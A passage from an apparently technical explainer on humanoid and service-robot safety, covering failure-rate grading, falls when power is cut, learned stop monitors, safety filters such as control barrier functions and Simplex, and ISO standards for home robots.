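The correct distance won't protect people if the curtain or the controller fails. The standard ISO 13849-1 therefore grades the reliability of each safety function from *Performance Level* (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. The grade depends largely on the *PFHD*, the probability per hour that the function fails dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't stop the machine when needed. PL d allows up to one such failure in a million hours, and PL e up to one in ten million.

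To calculate the PFHD, engineers start with how long each part lasts before it fails dangerously. For a contactor, they work this out from the number of times it can switch before it wears out. They then account for redundancy. If two contactors are wired in series in the supply line and one welds shut, the other can still cut the power.

Redundancy loses its value if nobody notices the first failure, because the machine then depends on the remaining contactor. The controller therefore checks after each stop that both contactors have opened. The share of dangerous failures that such checks detect is called *diagnostic coverage*, and it is at least 99% in the best systems.

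Overheating, for example, might disable both contactors at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On the cautious assumption that one failure in ten is of this kind, a second contactor can reduce the failure rate by a factor of ten at most, however good the checks are.

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, reproduce the company's figures for a standard emergency stop. The same hardware is assessed under ISO 13849-1 and under a parallel standard, IEC 62061:

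| Step | Main parts | PFHD, ISO 13849-1 | PFHD, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ISO total is well within PL e and amounts to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. If 10,000 such machines ran continuously, about two would have a dangerous failure every three years. Someone would get hurt only if they needed the stop before anyone found the fault.

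These numbers are less exact than they look, since the two methods differ by a factor of five on the same pair of contactors. The difference does not affect certification, because the IEC total also meets the top grade for machinery, Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 3. But a PFHD covers only equipment failures, so it would not include a curtain mounted too close or the death in 2018.

### The robot that falls when the power goes off

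The reaction step has an excellent figure because cutting the power makes an ordinary machine harmless. Engineers call such a machine *fail-passive*. For example, an arm with its brakes on stays in place without electricity or software.

A *dynamically stable* robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, has to keep balancing and may fall without power. Its safe state after a stop is usually standing still, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Cutting power, the established way to make a machine safe, can therefore make a walking robot fall. Ding and colleagues call this problem the *fail-passive gap*.

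Such a fall can be serious. Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, a panel convened by an engineers' association. Nearly all the models they examined had hard coverings of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. They warn that a robot of this weight could trap a pet, a toddler or an old person underneath it.

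If a rigid body 1.63 m tall topples about its base, a rough calculation puts the speed of its top at about √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63), or 6.9 m/s, when it reaches the floor. Under the force limits, an 8 kg arm that might touch someone's face could move at no more than 0.14 m/s. Real humanoids have knees and rarely fall so stiffly, but even a much slower fall would far exceed the limits.

A falling robot can also hit people who are a body length away. Adding the average humanoid's height to the 1.76 m in the earlier example gives about 3.4 m, which is more free space than many living rooms have. ISO 13855 doesn't require this extra distance because its scope excludes protection against falls under gravity (ISO, 2024).

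### A certified chain with an uncertified end

Ding and colleagues tested how much of the ordinary scheme still works with a humanoid. They put a Unitree G1 in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 m, where it carried a one-inch cube between two workstations. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency-stop button fed a Siemens safety controller, which sent stop commands to the robot over a wireless link. The system had no contactors. When it received a command, the robot was supposed to stop walking and stand still with its motors on.

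They split the response time into stages:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Command crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which gives the 1.76 m calculated earlier. That distance is longer than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot's own stop accounts for about nine tenths of it.

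Even 1.1 seconds may be too low. It includes the usual wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, but the system waits up to 192 milliseconds for a missing message before it orders a stop. Using the longer delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds and the distance just over 2 m. The robot might also be walking towards the curtain, and at 0.5 m/s it could get more than half a metre closer before it stopped. Ding and colleagues limited its speed and where it could walk for this reason, and they don't present their distance as certified.

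They then cut the communication in four ways: they switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the cable behind it and stopped the safety controller. They did each three times while the robot was moving. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This improves on some earlier designs. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an earlier version of its humanoid, Digit, would fall if it had trouble communicating with its external safety controller. But 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare, since a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still get through 12 in a row without falling about 7% of the time. Ding and colleagues planned 20 to 30 trials of each kind of disturbance, including someone walking in while the robot was mid-stride, but have left the remaining reliability results and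 a full measurement of stopping distance for a later study.

The curtain and the safety controller have known failure rates, so engineers can assess them in the usual way, but no PFHD exists for the last part of the chain. The humanoid has an onboard computer that isn't built for safety work and the manufacturer's balancing software in place of the two contactors. Nobody has established how often these fail dangerously, what share of their faults the robot would detect, or whether one fault could disable several parts together.

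More testing of the computer's hardware would not show how often the robot's reaction fails. A contactor wears out in much the same way wherever it is, so its maker can count switching cycles in a laboratory. But balancing software can run without fault and still let the robot fall because of a wet floor or the position of one foot, so a failure rate measured on one floor may be wrong on another. Without a figure for the robot's reaction, no total can be calculated for the whole chain, however good the other figures are.

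It isn't certain what kind of stop the robot performs. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but a category 1 stop ends with the power off, and this robot needs power to stay standing. Its stop therefore also resembles category 2, which is allowed for emergency stops only as an exception.

### Stopping in mid-step

A humanoid with both feet on the floor has a fairly wide base and can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put it down in the right place before it can stop, because its weight is already moving past the foot it is standing on.

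In a simple model, a legged robot is a weight at height h on top of a very light leg, moving forward at speed v. To stop, it must put its foot at the capture point, which is a distance of v × √(h/g) ahead of the weight, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h is 0.7 m, the capture point is 13 cm ahead at 0.5 m/s, 27 cm ahead at 1 m/s and 80 cm ahead at 3 m/s. A slow robot may be able to stop by pressing down with its toes, a faster one needs a long step, and above some speed one step is not enough.

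The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives. If somebody breaks the beam just after the robot has lifted its foot, the robot has to finish the step before it can stop. Ding and colleagues conclude that the separation distance must be based on the moment in the stride when stopping takes longest.

Harder braking is nearly always safer for an ordinary machine, but if a humanoid's feet stop too abruptly, its body keeps moving and tips over its toes. This can be a bigger problem on carpet than on a slippery floor, where the feet can slide a little and use up some of the motion. The robot should therefore stop as quickly as it can without falling, but that may be too slow to avoid hitting a person in front of it.

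### Predicting whether a stop will work

It would help to know in advance which stops will end in a fall. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this for a G1 that was moving objects from a conveyor. They copied moments from recordings of the robot at work into a simulator and triggered the emergency stop from each one. If the simulated robot fell or hit something, they labelled that moment unsafe. They then gathered more examples around the moments the network misclassified. The monitor can warn that the robot is about to enter a state from which it can't stop safely, and trigger the stop before that happens.

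When the robot stops, it also moves its arms to a fixed position. Most of the unsafe cases were not falls; typically, the robot's legs were still while its upper body hit something nearby. Sun and colleagues found that the danger was greatest when the robot was picking things up or putting them down. The tea robot would face the same problem beside the armchair, where its arms could hit the woman during a stop meant to protect her.

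In five new runs on the real robot, the monitor recognised 94% of the unsafe moments but also raised false alarms at 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, increasing the friction between the feet and the floor reduced the share of unsafe moments it recognised from 89% to 75%, because the robot began to trip in ways the network had not learned.

With the most cautious setting, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation but wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues say that a rate above 99% meets the requirement for SIL 2, one level below the top grade for machinery. That seems wrong, because a 99% success rate corresponds to SIL 2 only for a safety function needed about once a year or less. To reach SIL 2, a function that is constantly at work must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If, for example, the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour and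 the monitor missed 0.6% of them, it would fail about 6,000 times too often. The later Siemens study, by four engineers, three of whom also worked on the monitor, more carefully describes it as a way to reduce risk and says it doesn't provide a certifiable PFHD by itself.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) is about what a humanoid robot does after somebody presses the stop button. The software has a learned way of stopping, and it separately estimates the probability that the stop will succeed and how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if both estimates have been good for the last five readings, which span a tenth of a second. Otherwise it lets its joints sink against resistance, which is called damping.

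In simulation, a G1 started from 179,650 postures and speeds taken from recordings of human movement and stopped successfully in 96.4% of cases. At speeds below 2 m/s, the success rate stayed above 94%. It dropped between 2 and 3 m/s, which fits the simple capture-point model.

In a separate simulated test, 797 of 16,161 attempts to stop would have ended in a fall. The software identified all but 31 of these and triggered a damped fall instead. It also triggered a damped fall in 1,491 cases where the robot could have stopped on its feet, so the total number of falls, damped or not, rose from 797 to 2,288. The extra falls are worth accepting only if a damped fall is far less dangerous to people nearby than a failed stop. Long and colleagues left the design of a better fall to others.

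They also ran five routines on a real G1, 30 times each. The hardest, which the software had rated very risky, failed 28 times. The three easiest failed five times in 90 runs. Three of those failures came from the easiest routine, the only one whose estimated danger had stayed within the software's limit for attempting a stop. The researchers had not recorded the robot's position, so they inferred the falls from the software's own estimates, which are weaker evidence than a count from video would be.

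### Collapsing, kneeling and wheels

Another remedy is to make the fall less dangerous. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged humanoid that weighs about 80 kg. Its founder told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Mint, that if a joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Falling straight down greatly reduces the area in which the robot can hit someone, but it wouldn't protect a child sitting at its feet. The robot also has to detect the fault in time and keep enough control of its other joints to fold up.

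Agility has moved more gradually. It gave Digit an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The controller's safety functions meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, but that rating doesn't necessarily cover the software that keeps Digit upright. Agility decided these measures weren't enough and kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

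In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. The company has a strong commercial reason to remove them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) quotes an executive who says a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. Digit 5 can move out of someone's way, stand still or sit down, depending on where the person is. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

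Kneeling is a sensible response because a robot that is low and well supported doesn't have far to fall. This matters especially for Digit 5, which techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* lists at 129 kg and 1.81 m. But kneeling takes time, which counts towards T. Someone who appears round a corner 2 m away and keeps walking at 1.6 m/s will reach the robot in 1.25 seconds. If the robot needs longer than that to detect the person and kneel, the person will arrive while it is still moving. A robot can also lose its balance as it kneels down.

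The new design also makes detection harder to certify. A light curtain registers anything that blocks a beam, whereas Digit 5 uses AI and several vision sensors to recognise people. Such a system can miss someone without any part breaking, so its hardware failure rate covers only some of the risk. Agility says that the performance of AI used for safety must be measured, and that monitoring must continue after delivery. The company plans to give customers early access in the first half of 2027. Its robots have worked 65,000 hours so far, but these were earlier models operating behind barriers.

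A wheeled base avoids much of the trouble. Dexmate, a California company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its robot, and its co-founder told the Wall Street Journal that it "will not fall". That is nearly right on a level floor. A wheeled robot tips forward if it brakes harder than g × a/h, where a is how far the front wheels are ahead of its centre of mass and h is the height of that centre. If a is 25 cm and h is 40 cm, the robot can brake at up to 6.1 metres per second squared. If it lifts a heavy box and raises h to 90 cm, the limit falls to 2.7. Stretching its arms forward also lowers the limit, because it reduces a. Engineers can calculate these limits beforehand, and the robot will stay upright without power once it has stopped. However, a robot that has to balance on two wheels has the same problem as one with legs.

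Legs help a robot climb stairs and cross rough ground, so whether a home robot needs them depends on the building. The woman in the armchair would lose little if her robot had wheels instead, unless there are stairs to her kitchen. In a ground-floor flat, legs probably don't offer enough to justify the risk of the robot falling.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could fall if they lose power. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the industry has struggled to agree on what a humanoid is. The working group therefore based the standard's scope on the risk of falling. The scope includes four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots, but excludes a humanoid upper body on a stable base.

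ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, in which the committee's members review the text before a wider vote. It was still under review in September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, on a 36-month schedule that is fast for a standard. If Agility keeps to its own schedule, Digit 5 will be on general sale some months earlier.

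Prather and Keller called stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoids and proposed dividing the work among three organisations. ASTM, an American standards body, would lead on test methods, the IEEE on ways to measure performance, and ISO on safety thresholds. All three seem necessary, because a rule that a robot must stop without falling is of little use until people agree on how hard to push the robot, what floor to test it on, and how many falls per thousand stops to allow.

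The new standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover household robots, including humanoids, or robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part, on how companies should integrate the covered robots into particular jobs, will follow separately.

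## Software that overrides unsafe movements

An emergency stop halts the whole robot, even when moving more slowly or a few centimetres to the left would have been enough. A *safety filter* is software that checks each commanded movement and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state. If the tea robot swings its arm too fast towards the woman, a filter can slow the arm and let the robot carry on.

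### Checking a controller that nobody can fully test

Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera pictures and an instruction into motor commands. Nobody can list these commands in advance, because they depend on the pictures. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of just 20 by 20 pixels, and a robot's cameras produce much larger ones. Engineers can test thousands of scenes, but these probably won't include the woman's living room as it looks on a particular afternoon.

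A model can also be good at its task but unsafe. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, ran a general-purpose model called π0.5 in simulated scenes that contained an object it was supposed to leave alone. The model completed the task in 63% of episodes but disturbed the object in 66%.

Engineers can instead leave the model unproved and prove a simpler component that monitors it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software while the equipment was running. The architecture combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

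*Certified Control* (2021) describes the usual rule for when the monitor should switch to the safe controller. Engineers work out the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the safe controller can always keep the system out of danger. The monitor switches when the system reaches the edge of that region. For a wheeled tea robot, the safe controller might brake while holding the cup level. The recovery region would then contain every combination of speed and distance from which the robot can still brake in time.

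The safe controller only has to prevent unsafe movements, while the main controller also has to do the robot's job, such as serving tea. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex, and it makes a safety proof practical. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that in Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, the safe controller is just a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

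In the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once the monitor switches to it (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). A tea robot that shut down permanently whenever somebody walked past would be useless, so later versions return control to the main controller when the danger is over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that also removes the need to verify the safe controller in advance, because the software checks that controller's plans while the system is running.

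### Control barrier functions

Switching between two controllers can make a robot's movements abrupt. A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections. The method has three steps:

1. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the state x, which includes the positions of the robot and the person. It must be zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one.
2. They require that dh/dt ≥ −α h(x), where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number. A robot with plenty of margin may use some of it up quickly. As h shrinks, it has to use up the rest more slowly, and at h = 0 it may not lose any more.
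3. In each control cycle, the software finds the command u that is closest to the requested command u_req and still meets the condition. In symbols, it minimises |u − u_req|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h(x).

Suppose the robot is 1.0 m from the woman and must never come closer than 0.4 m. A simple choice is h = d − 0.4, where d is the distance, so h is now 0.6. If she is sitting still and the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α × (d − 0.4). With α = 2 per second, the robot may not exceed 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 m/s. If the model outputs a command of 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged, but it reduces a command of 1.5 m/s to 1.2 m/s. The limit falls as the robot gets closer, to 0.6 m/s at 0.7 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.5 m.

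The robot's permitted speed also depends on how the person moves. If she leans towards the robot at 0.8 m/s, her speed counts towards the same limit, and the robot may approach at only 0.4 m/s. If a visitor walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.4 m/s, and if a wall is behind it, no command meets the limit.

A real arm needs many such conditions at once, because any part of it could hit someone. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) placed 679 points on an arm and the object it was holding, and gave each point two conditions. Finding the closest permitted command still took about 1.4 milliseconds.

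### When the robot can't brake hard enough

The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A robot carrying a full cup may be able to brake at only 1 metre per second squared. From 1.2 m/s it needs v²/2b = 0.72 m to stop, where b is the braking rate, but it has only 0.6 m before the minimum distance. It would stop 28 cm from the woman, even though h was well above zero when the filter allowed the speed.

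The remedy is to include the stopping distance in the function:

h = d − 0.4 − v²/2b

This h is negative as soon as the robot is going too fast to stop in time. At 1.0 m from a person sitting still, it limits the speed to √(2 × 1 × 0.6), or about 1.1 m/s. When h reaches zero, the robot must brake as hard as it can, which by definition it can do. For a two-legged robot, b is harder to specify because it depends on where the robot is in its stride.

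Engineers can also apply the barrier condition twice, first to the distance and then to its rate of change. *Can I join you?* (2026) uses this technique, called a high-order barrier function, for humanoids that reposition themselves within a group. The final command must still stay within the robot's acceleration limits, so the researchers describe their filter as a safety intervention rather than a guarantee against collisions.

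### Computing when it is too late

An engineer can find a good h by hand for a robot approaching a person in a straight line, but this is much harder for an arm with seven joints in a cluttered room. *Reachability analysis* instead computes the dangerous states directly. The software starts with every state in which the robot is touching the person, then works backwards to find every state from which no action by the robot can prevent a collision. The robot may do anything that keeps it out of this set. In the braking example with a person who sits still, the edge of the set is the curve where the new h equals zero.

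The difficulty is the amount of computation. A common method divides each dimension of the state into steps and calculates a value for every combination. If the state is just distance and speed, 100 steps in each give 10,000 combinations. An arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, which give 10²⁸ combinations. A computer that handled a billion combinations a second would take more than 20 times the age of the universe to finish.

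Some researchers avoid this grid by checking a short time ahead. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) does this with software called SARA shield. In each cycle, the software plans the next small movement and adds a braking manoeuvre to bring the arm to a full stop. It then draws simple rounded shapes around everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could be before the arm stops, deliberately making the shapes too large. If the arm's shapes don't overlap the person's, the arm makes the movement. If they do, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. Since the arm starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, it remains safe from one cycle to the next.

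This is fast but cautious. With the stopping time and walking speed from the first light-curtain example, the shape around the woman's hand extends 48 cm in every direction, even when she is asleep.

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The safe controller can always take over in time | The safe controller and switching rule are correct, and the monitor knows the true state |
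| Barrier function | If h starts at zero or above, it stays there | The model of the robot is correct, a permitted command always exists, and the motors carry it out |
| Backward reachability | The robot never enters a state from which a collision is unavoidable | The assumed limits on how the robot and the person can move are correct |
| Forward reachability with a braking plan | The robot can stop before contact | The person stays below the assumed speed, and errors and delays in measuring their position stay within known bounds |

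None of these versions would let the robot put a cup into the woman's hand, because they all try to prevent contact. A filter can instead limit how hard the robot makes contact. *ContactRL* (2025) uses a barrier that keeps kinetic energy (½mv²) below a maximum, and SARA shield can also allow contact at low energy. For the clamped forearm in the earlier example, limiting an 8 kg arm to 0.28 m/s limits its kinetic energy to about 0.3 joules.

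### Trials on arms and humanoids

Agarwal tested a filter on a small physical arm doing tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, with a bottle or box in the way. In some trials, somebody carried the obstacle across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task 11 times with the filter and 13 without. The reduction in contacts is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in finished tasks could easily be.

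Wilkinson and colleagues put their filter on a larger arm that was moving a banana into a bowl. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, but the arm completed the task twice and the barrier value stayed positive throughout. This shows that the method can work around a person, but one trial is too few to estimate how often it fails. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23% to 91%. The share of completed tasks rose from 49% to 56%, partly because collisions had been ruining some tasks.

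The filter should in principle have prevented every collision. Some of the remaining collisions happened because the sensors did not detect an obstacle or a held object slipped in the gripper, and others came from quirks of the simulator. When the filter ignored the held object, the collision-free share fell from 91% to 77%. A filter that protected the woman from the arm but not from the cup would have the same weakness.

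In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an operator remotely steered the hand of a 100 kg humanoid towards a box. The safety filter included an extra margin, chosen by an engineer, for errors in its model of the robot. With a larger margin, the hand avoided the box in all four approaches. With a smaller one, the filter failed in all three approaches, and the simplified shapes that represented the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm.

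Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, had a Unitree G1 operate one of two neighbouring wall switches while a filter kept its tool 5 cm from the other. The operator completed 10 of 12 operations, and both failures came in the rounds when the operator had changed the target. The operator also deliberately pushed the tool towards the wrong switch in every round, but the tool never operated that switch. However, the filter's map of the scene stayed fixed once the robot started work, so it wouldn't have included a hand that someone put between the switches.

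*SPARK* (2025) comes closer to what a home robot would need. In its demonstration, a G1 moves its arms away from an approaching human hand and returns to its task once the hand has gone. As in most of this work, the people involved knew what the robot would do, which a visitor reaching for something in a home would not.

### Filters that take their limits from language

A filter that uses only shapes and distances would let the robot carry a full cup over a laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines a barrier filter with a language model to prevent this. The system builds a labelled map of the scene from camera images, and the language model identifies which positions are unsafe for the object in the gripper. If it identifies the space above the laptop as unsafe for a cup of water, the software adds a column over the laptop to the areas the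 arm must avoid. The model's output can also lower the permitted speed of approach where caution is needed, or require the cup to stay upright.

In 40 remotely controlled movements of a real arm, the full filter allowed no violations. A filter with only the geometric limits let the arm break a rule about meaning up to 65% of the time while carrying water. The full filter didn't slow people down in a small user study, where they completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it.

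The arm never violated the rules the language model had produced, but those rules could still be wrong. On a separate set of just over 50 constraints, the model found 99% of those people had listed, but only 60% of the ones it proposed were correct. Most of its mistakes were needless restrictions, which are safer than missing ones but make the robot less useful.

Other ways of using language have been less reliable. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that learns to follow a spoken or written limit without an explicit map. The robot still touched the forbidden object in 26% of the trials on one task and 38% on another. In one of Agarwal's tests, the language model named the wrong object in 6 of 624 simulated episodes, and the filter protected that object instead. If the tea robot's filter protected a cushion instead of the woman, the robot could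 hit her even if all the filter's calculations were correct.

### How filters fail

A filter can't keep the robot away from a person it hasn't detected. The robot can cause this problem itself, as *Physical AI* notes, because a reaching arm may block its own camera's view. A wrong interpretation can be as bad as a missed detection. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its software misread the situation, so the taxi pulled over, which is usually sensible, when it should have stayed where it was.

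The filter's model of the robot can be wrong too. The 100 kg humanoid's mass was listed as 96 kg in its software, but a scale showed 102 kg. In simulations where the robot's parts were 20% heavier than in the software's model, an ordinary barrier filter failed to prevent about half of the collisions, whatever the value of α.

Delay has a similar effect. If the filter uses a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old, a robot approaching at 1.2 m/s is already 12 cm closer than the reading shows. Wilkinson and colleagues add that a fast enough obstacle can require the arm to move faster than its motors allow, even with perfect sensors.

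Sometimes the conditions conflict. If the woman is in front of the arm and her grandchild is behind it, moving away from one may mean moving towards the other. Researchers handle this in different ways, none fully satisfactory. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025), a G1 had to put both arms into a cabinet, and the software had to relax some of its limits. Liu and colleagues' filter holds the arm still when it can't find a permitted command in time. Agarwal's filter sends the unfiltered command, which seems the worst choice near a person.

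Holding still is usually safer, but the robot can get stuck if the learned model keeps requesting a movement that the filter blocks. On one group of simulated tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced the completion rate from 50% to 39%. Some failures occurred because the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn that robots which only avoid people may stop too often to be useful. They recommend considering safety when the robot plans its movements, so that the filter rarely has to step in.

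### What a proof leaves out

The proof for a barrier function is mathematically sound, but it applies only to h, which depends on measurements. If the camera overestimates the woman's distance by 30 cm, the filter will let the arm come within 10 cm of her while keeping h at zero or above. The proof also doesn't cover the temperature of the tea or the risk of the robot falling over unless someone has included these in h.

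Better measurements would not prevent every collision. In one of Agarwal's simulated tests, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 22% of episodes when the filter relied on cameras, and in 18% when the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and movement. The filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, only approximates how the rest of the arm will move, and checks at intervals instead of continuously. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a proven one.

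Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tried to include perception error in the calculation. Their software uses cameras to predict where each of a person's joints will be, then draws a sphere around each prediction. They used recorded movements to size the spheres so that a sphere should contain the joint's true position 99.99% of the time. The resulting regions had less than a seventh the volume of regions based on a fixed maximum speed. SARA shield then checked the robot arm's movements against the smaller regions. In trials with a real arm, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it.

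To estimate how often the system would fail, they replayed the predictions that had missed at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot. Four of these replays led to a dangerous contact. They calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that the system would fail dangerously less than 0.95 times in a million hours, just inside the limit for PL d. They describe meeting this limit as necessary but not sufficient for that grade, partly because the system has no backup hardware.

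The figure also depends on how people behave. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, so a robot that spent much longer beside the armchair would probably exceed the limit. The researchers left out recorded movements faster than 2 m/s, though someone throwing out an arm to break a fall may well exceed that speed. They also assumed only one person was present, so the result doesn't cover a second person, such as a grandchild, running in while the robot is working.

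## Living with a robot at home

Engineers keep people safe in factories partly by controlling who comes near the robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an April 2026 working draft of rules common to industrial and service robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. Service robots may have users of any age or ability. The tea robot has to be safe for the woman in the armchair, her grandchild, the dog, and a plumber who has never seen a robot.

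### Workplace assumptions that fail at home

A worker who enters a robot cell has normally been trained, and a supervisor can deal with anyone who props the gate open. At home, a toddler can't learn the rules and a person with dementia may forget them. An engineer can also measure a factory cell once and bolt the light curtain in the right place, but the layout of a living room changes whenever somebody moves a chair.

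A home robot may also run for much longer than a robot that works single shifts. A safety function at the limit of PL d fails dangerously once in a million hours on average. Ten years of single shifts come to about 20,000 hours, and the chance of such a failure in that time is about 2%. A care robot that stays on day and night runs for about 87,600 hours over the same period, and the chance rises to about 8%. Most households have no maintenance engineer to notice the fault before somebody needs the function.

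The contact limits came from tests on healthy adults who could tell the researchers when the contact hurt. Someone with nerve damage may feel nothing, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to explain what is wrong. Fragile bones can break under a force that would only hurt a younger person, so a limit based on pain gives people with fragile bones less protection against injury.

Children are also easier to knock over. If a 12 kg toddler's heels are 6 cm behind the centre of gravity, a steady push of about 12 N (12 × 9.81 × 0.06 / 0.6) at a height of 60 cm will start to tip the child backwards. ISO allows 140 N on an adult's chest. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a safety claim should specify the intended users, the task, the surroundings and the kinds of contact allowed. In their extreme example, a robot working near a premature baby's head or airway would need evidence specific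 to that baby's vulnerability.

Homes are often empty, which can keep people away from a working robot much as a fence does. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but points out that slowness matters little if the robot works while its owner is out. This doesn't help people who need a robot because they can't easily go out.

### ISO 13482 and its successor

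The international standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, whatever the age or capability of the user. Where appropriate, it also covers harm to pets and property. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* gives examples of what these robots do, including fetching drinks, combing hair and helping someone out of the bath.

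According to the standard, no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions existed in 2014. ISO suggested that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. The first edition therefore covered these groups, who are the easiest to hurt, without complete figures.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a draft of the second edition. It adds professional service robots and clauses on cyber security, data protection and the use of lifts, but removes the clauses on robots that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices, and vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that have their own standards. Its scope no longer mentions pets. No annex title mentions children or older people, so the draft may still lack figures for them.

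The draft also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. Read literally, this would exclude NEO, a 30 kg humanoid that the American company 1X put on sale to households in October 2025. 1X's *NEO* lists a top running speed of 6.2 m/s, or about 22 km/h. Limiting its speed should solve the problem, since a home robot doesn't need to move that fast.

For most hazards, the draft follows the same order:

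1. Inherently safe design. For example, the maker gives the tea robot a light arm with no places where fingers can get trapped.
2. Safeguards and other protective measures. A sensor could stop the arm when a child comes close.
3. Information for use, such as a warning in the manual about the risks that remain.
4. Verification and validation, in which the maker checks that the measures work.

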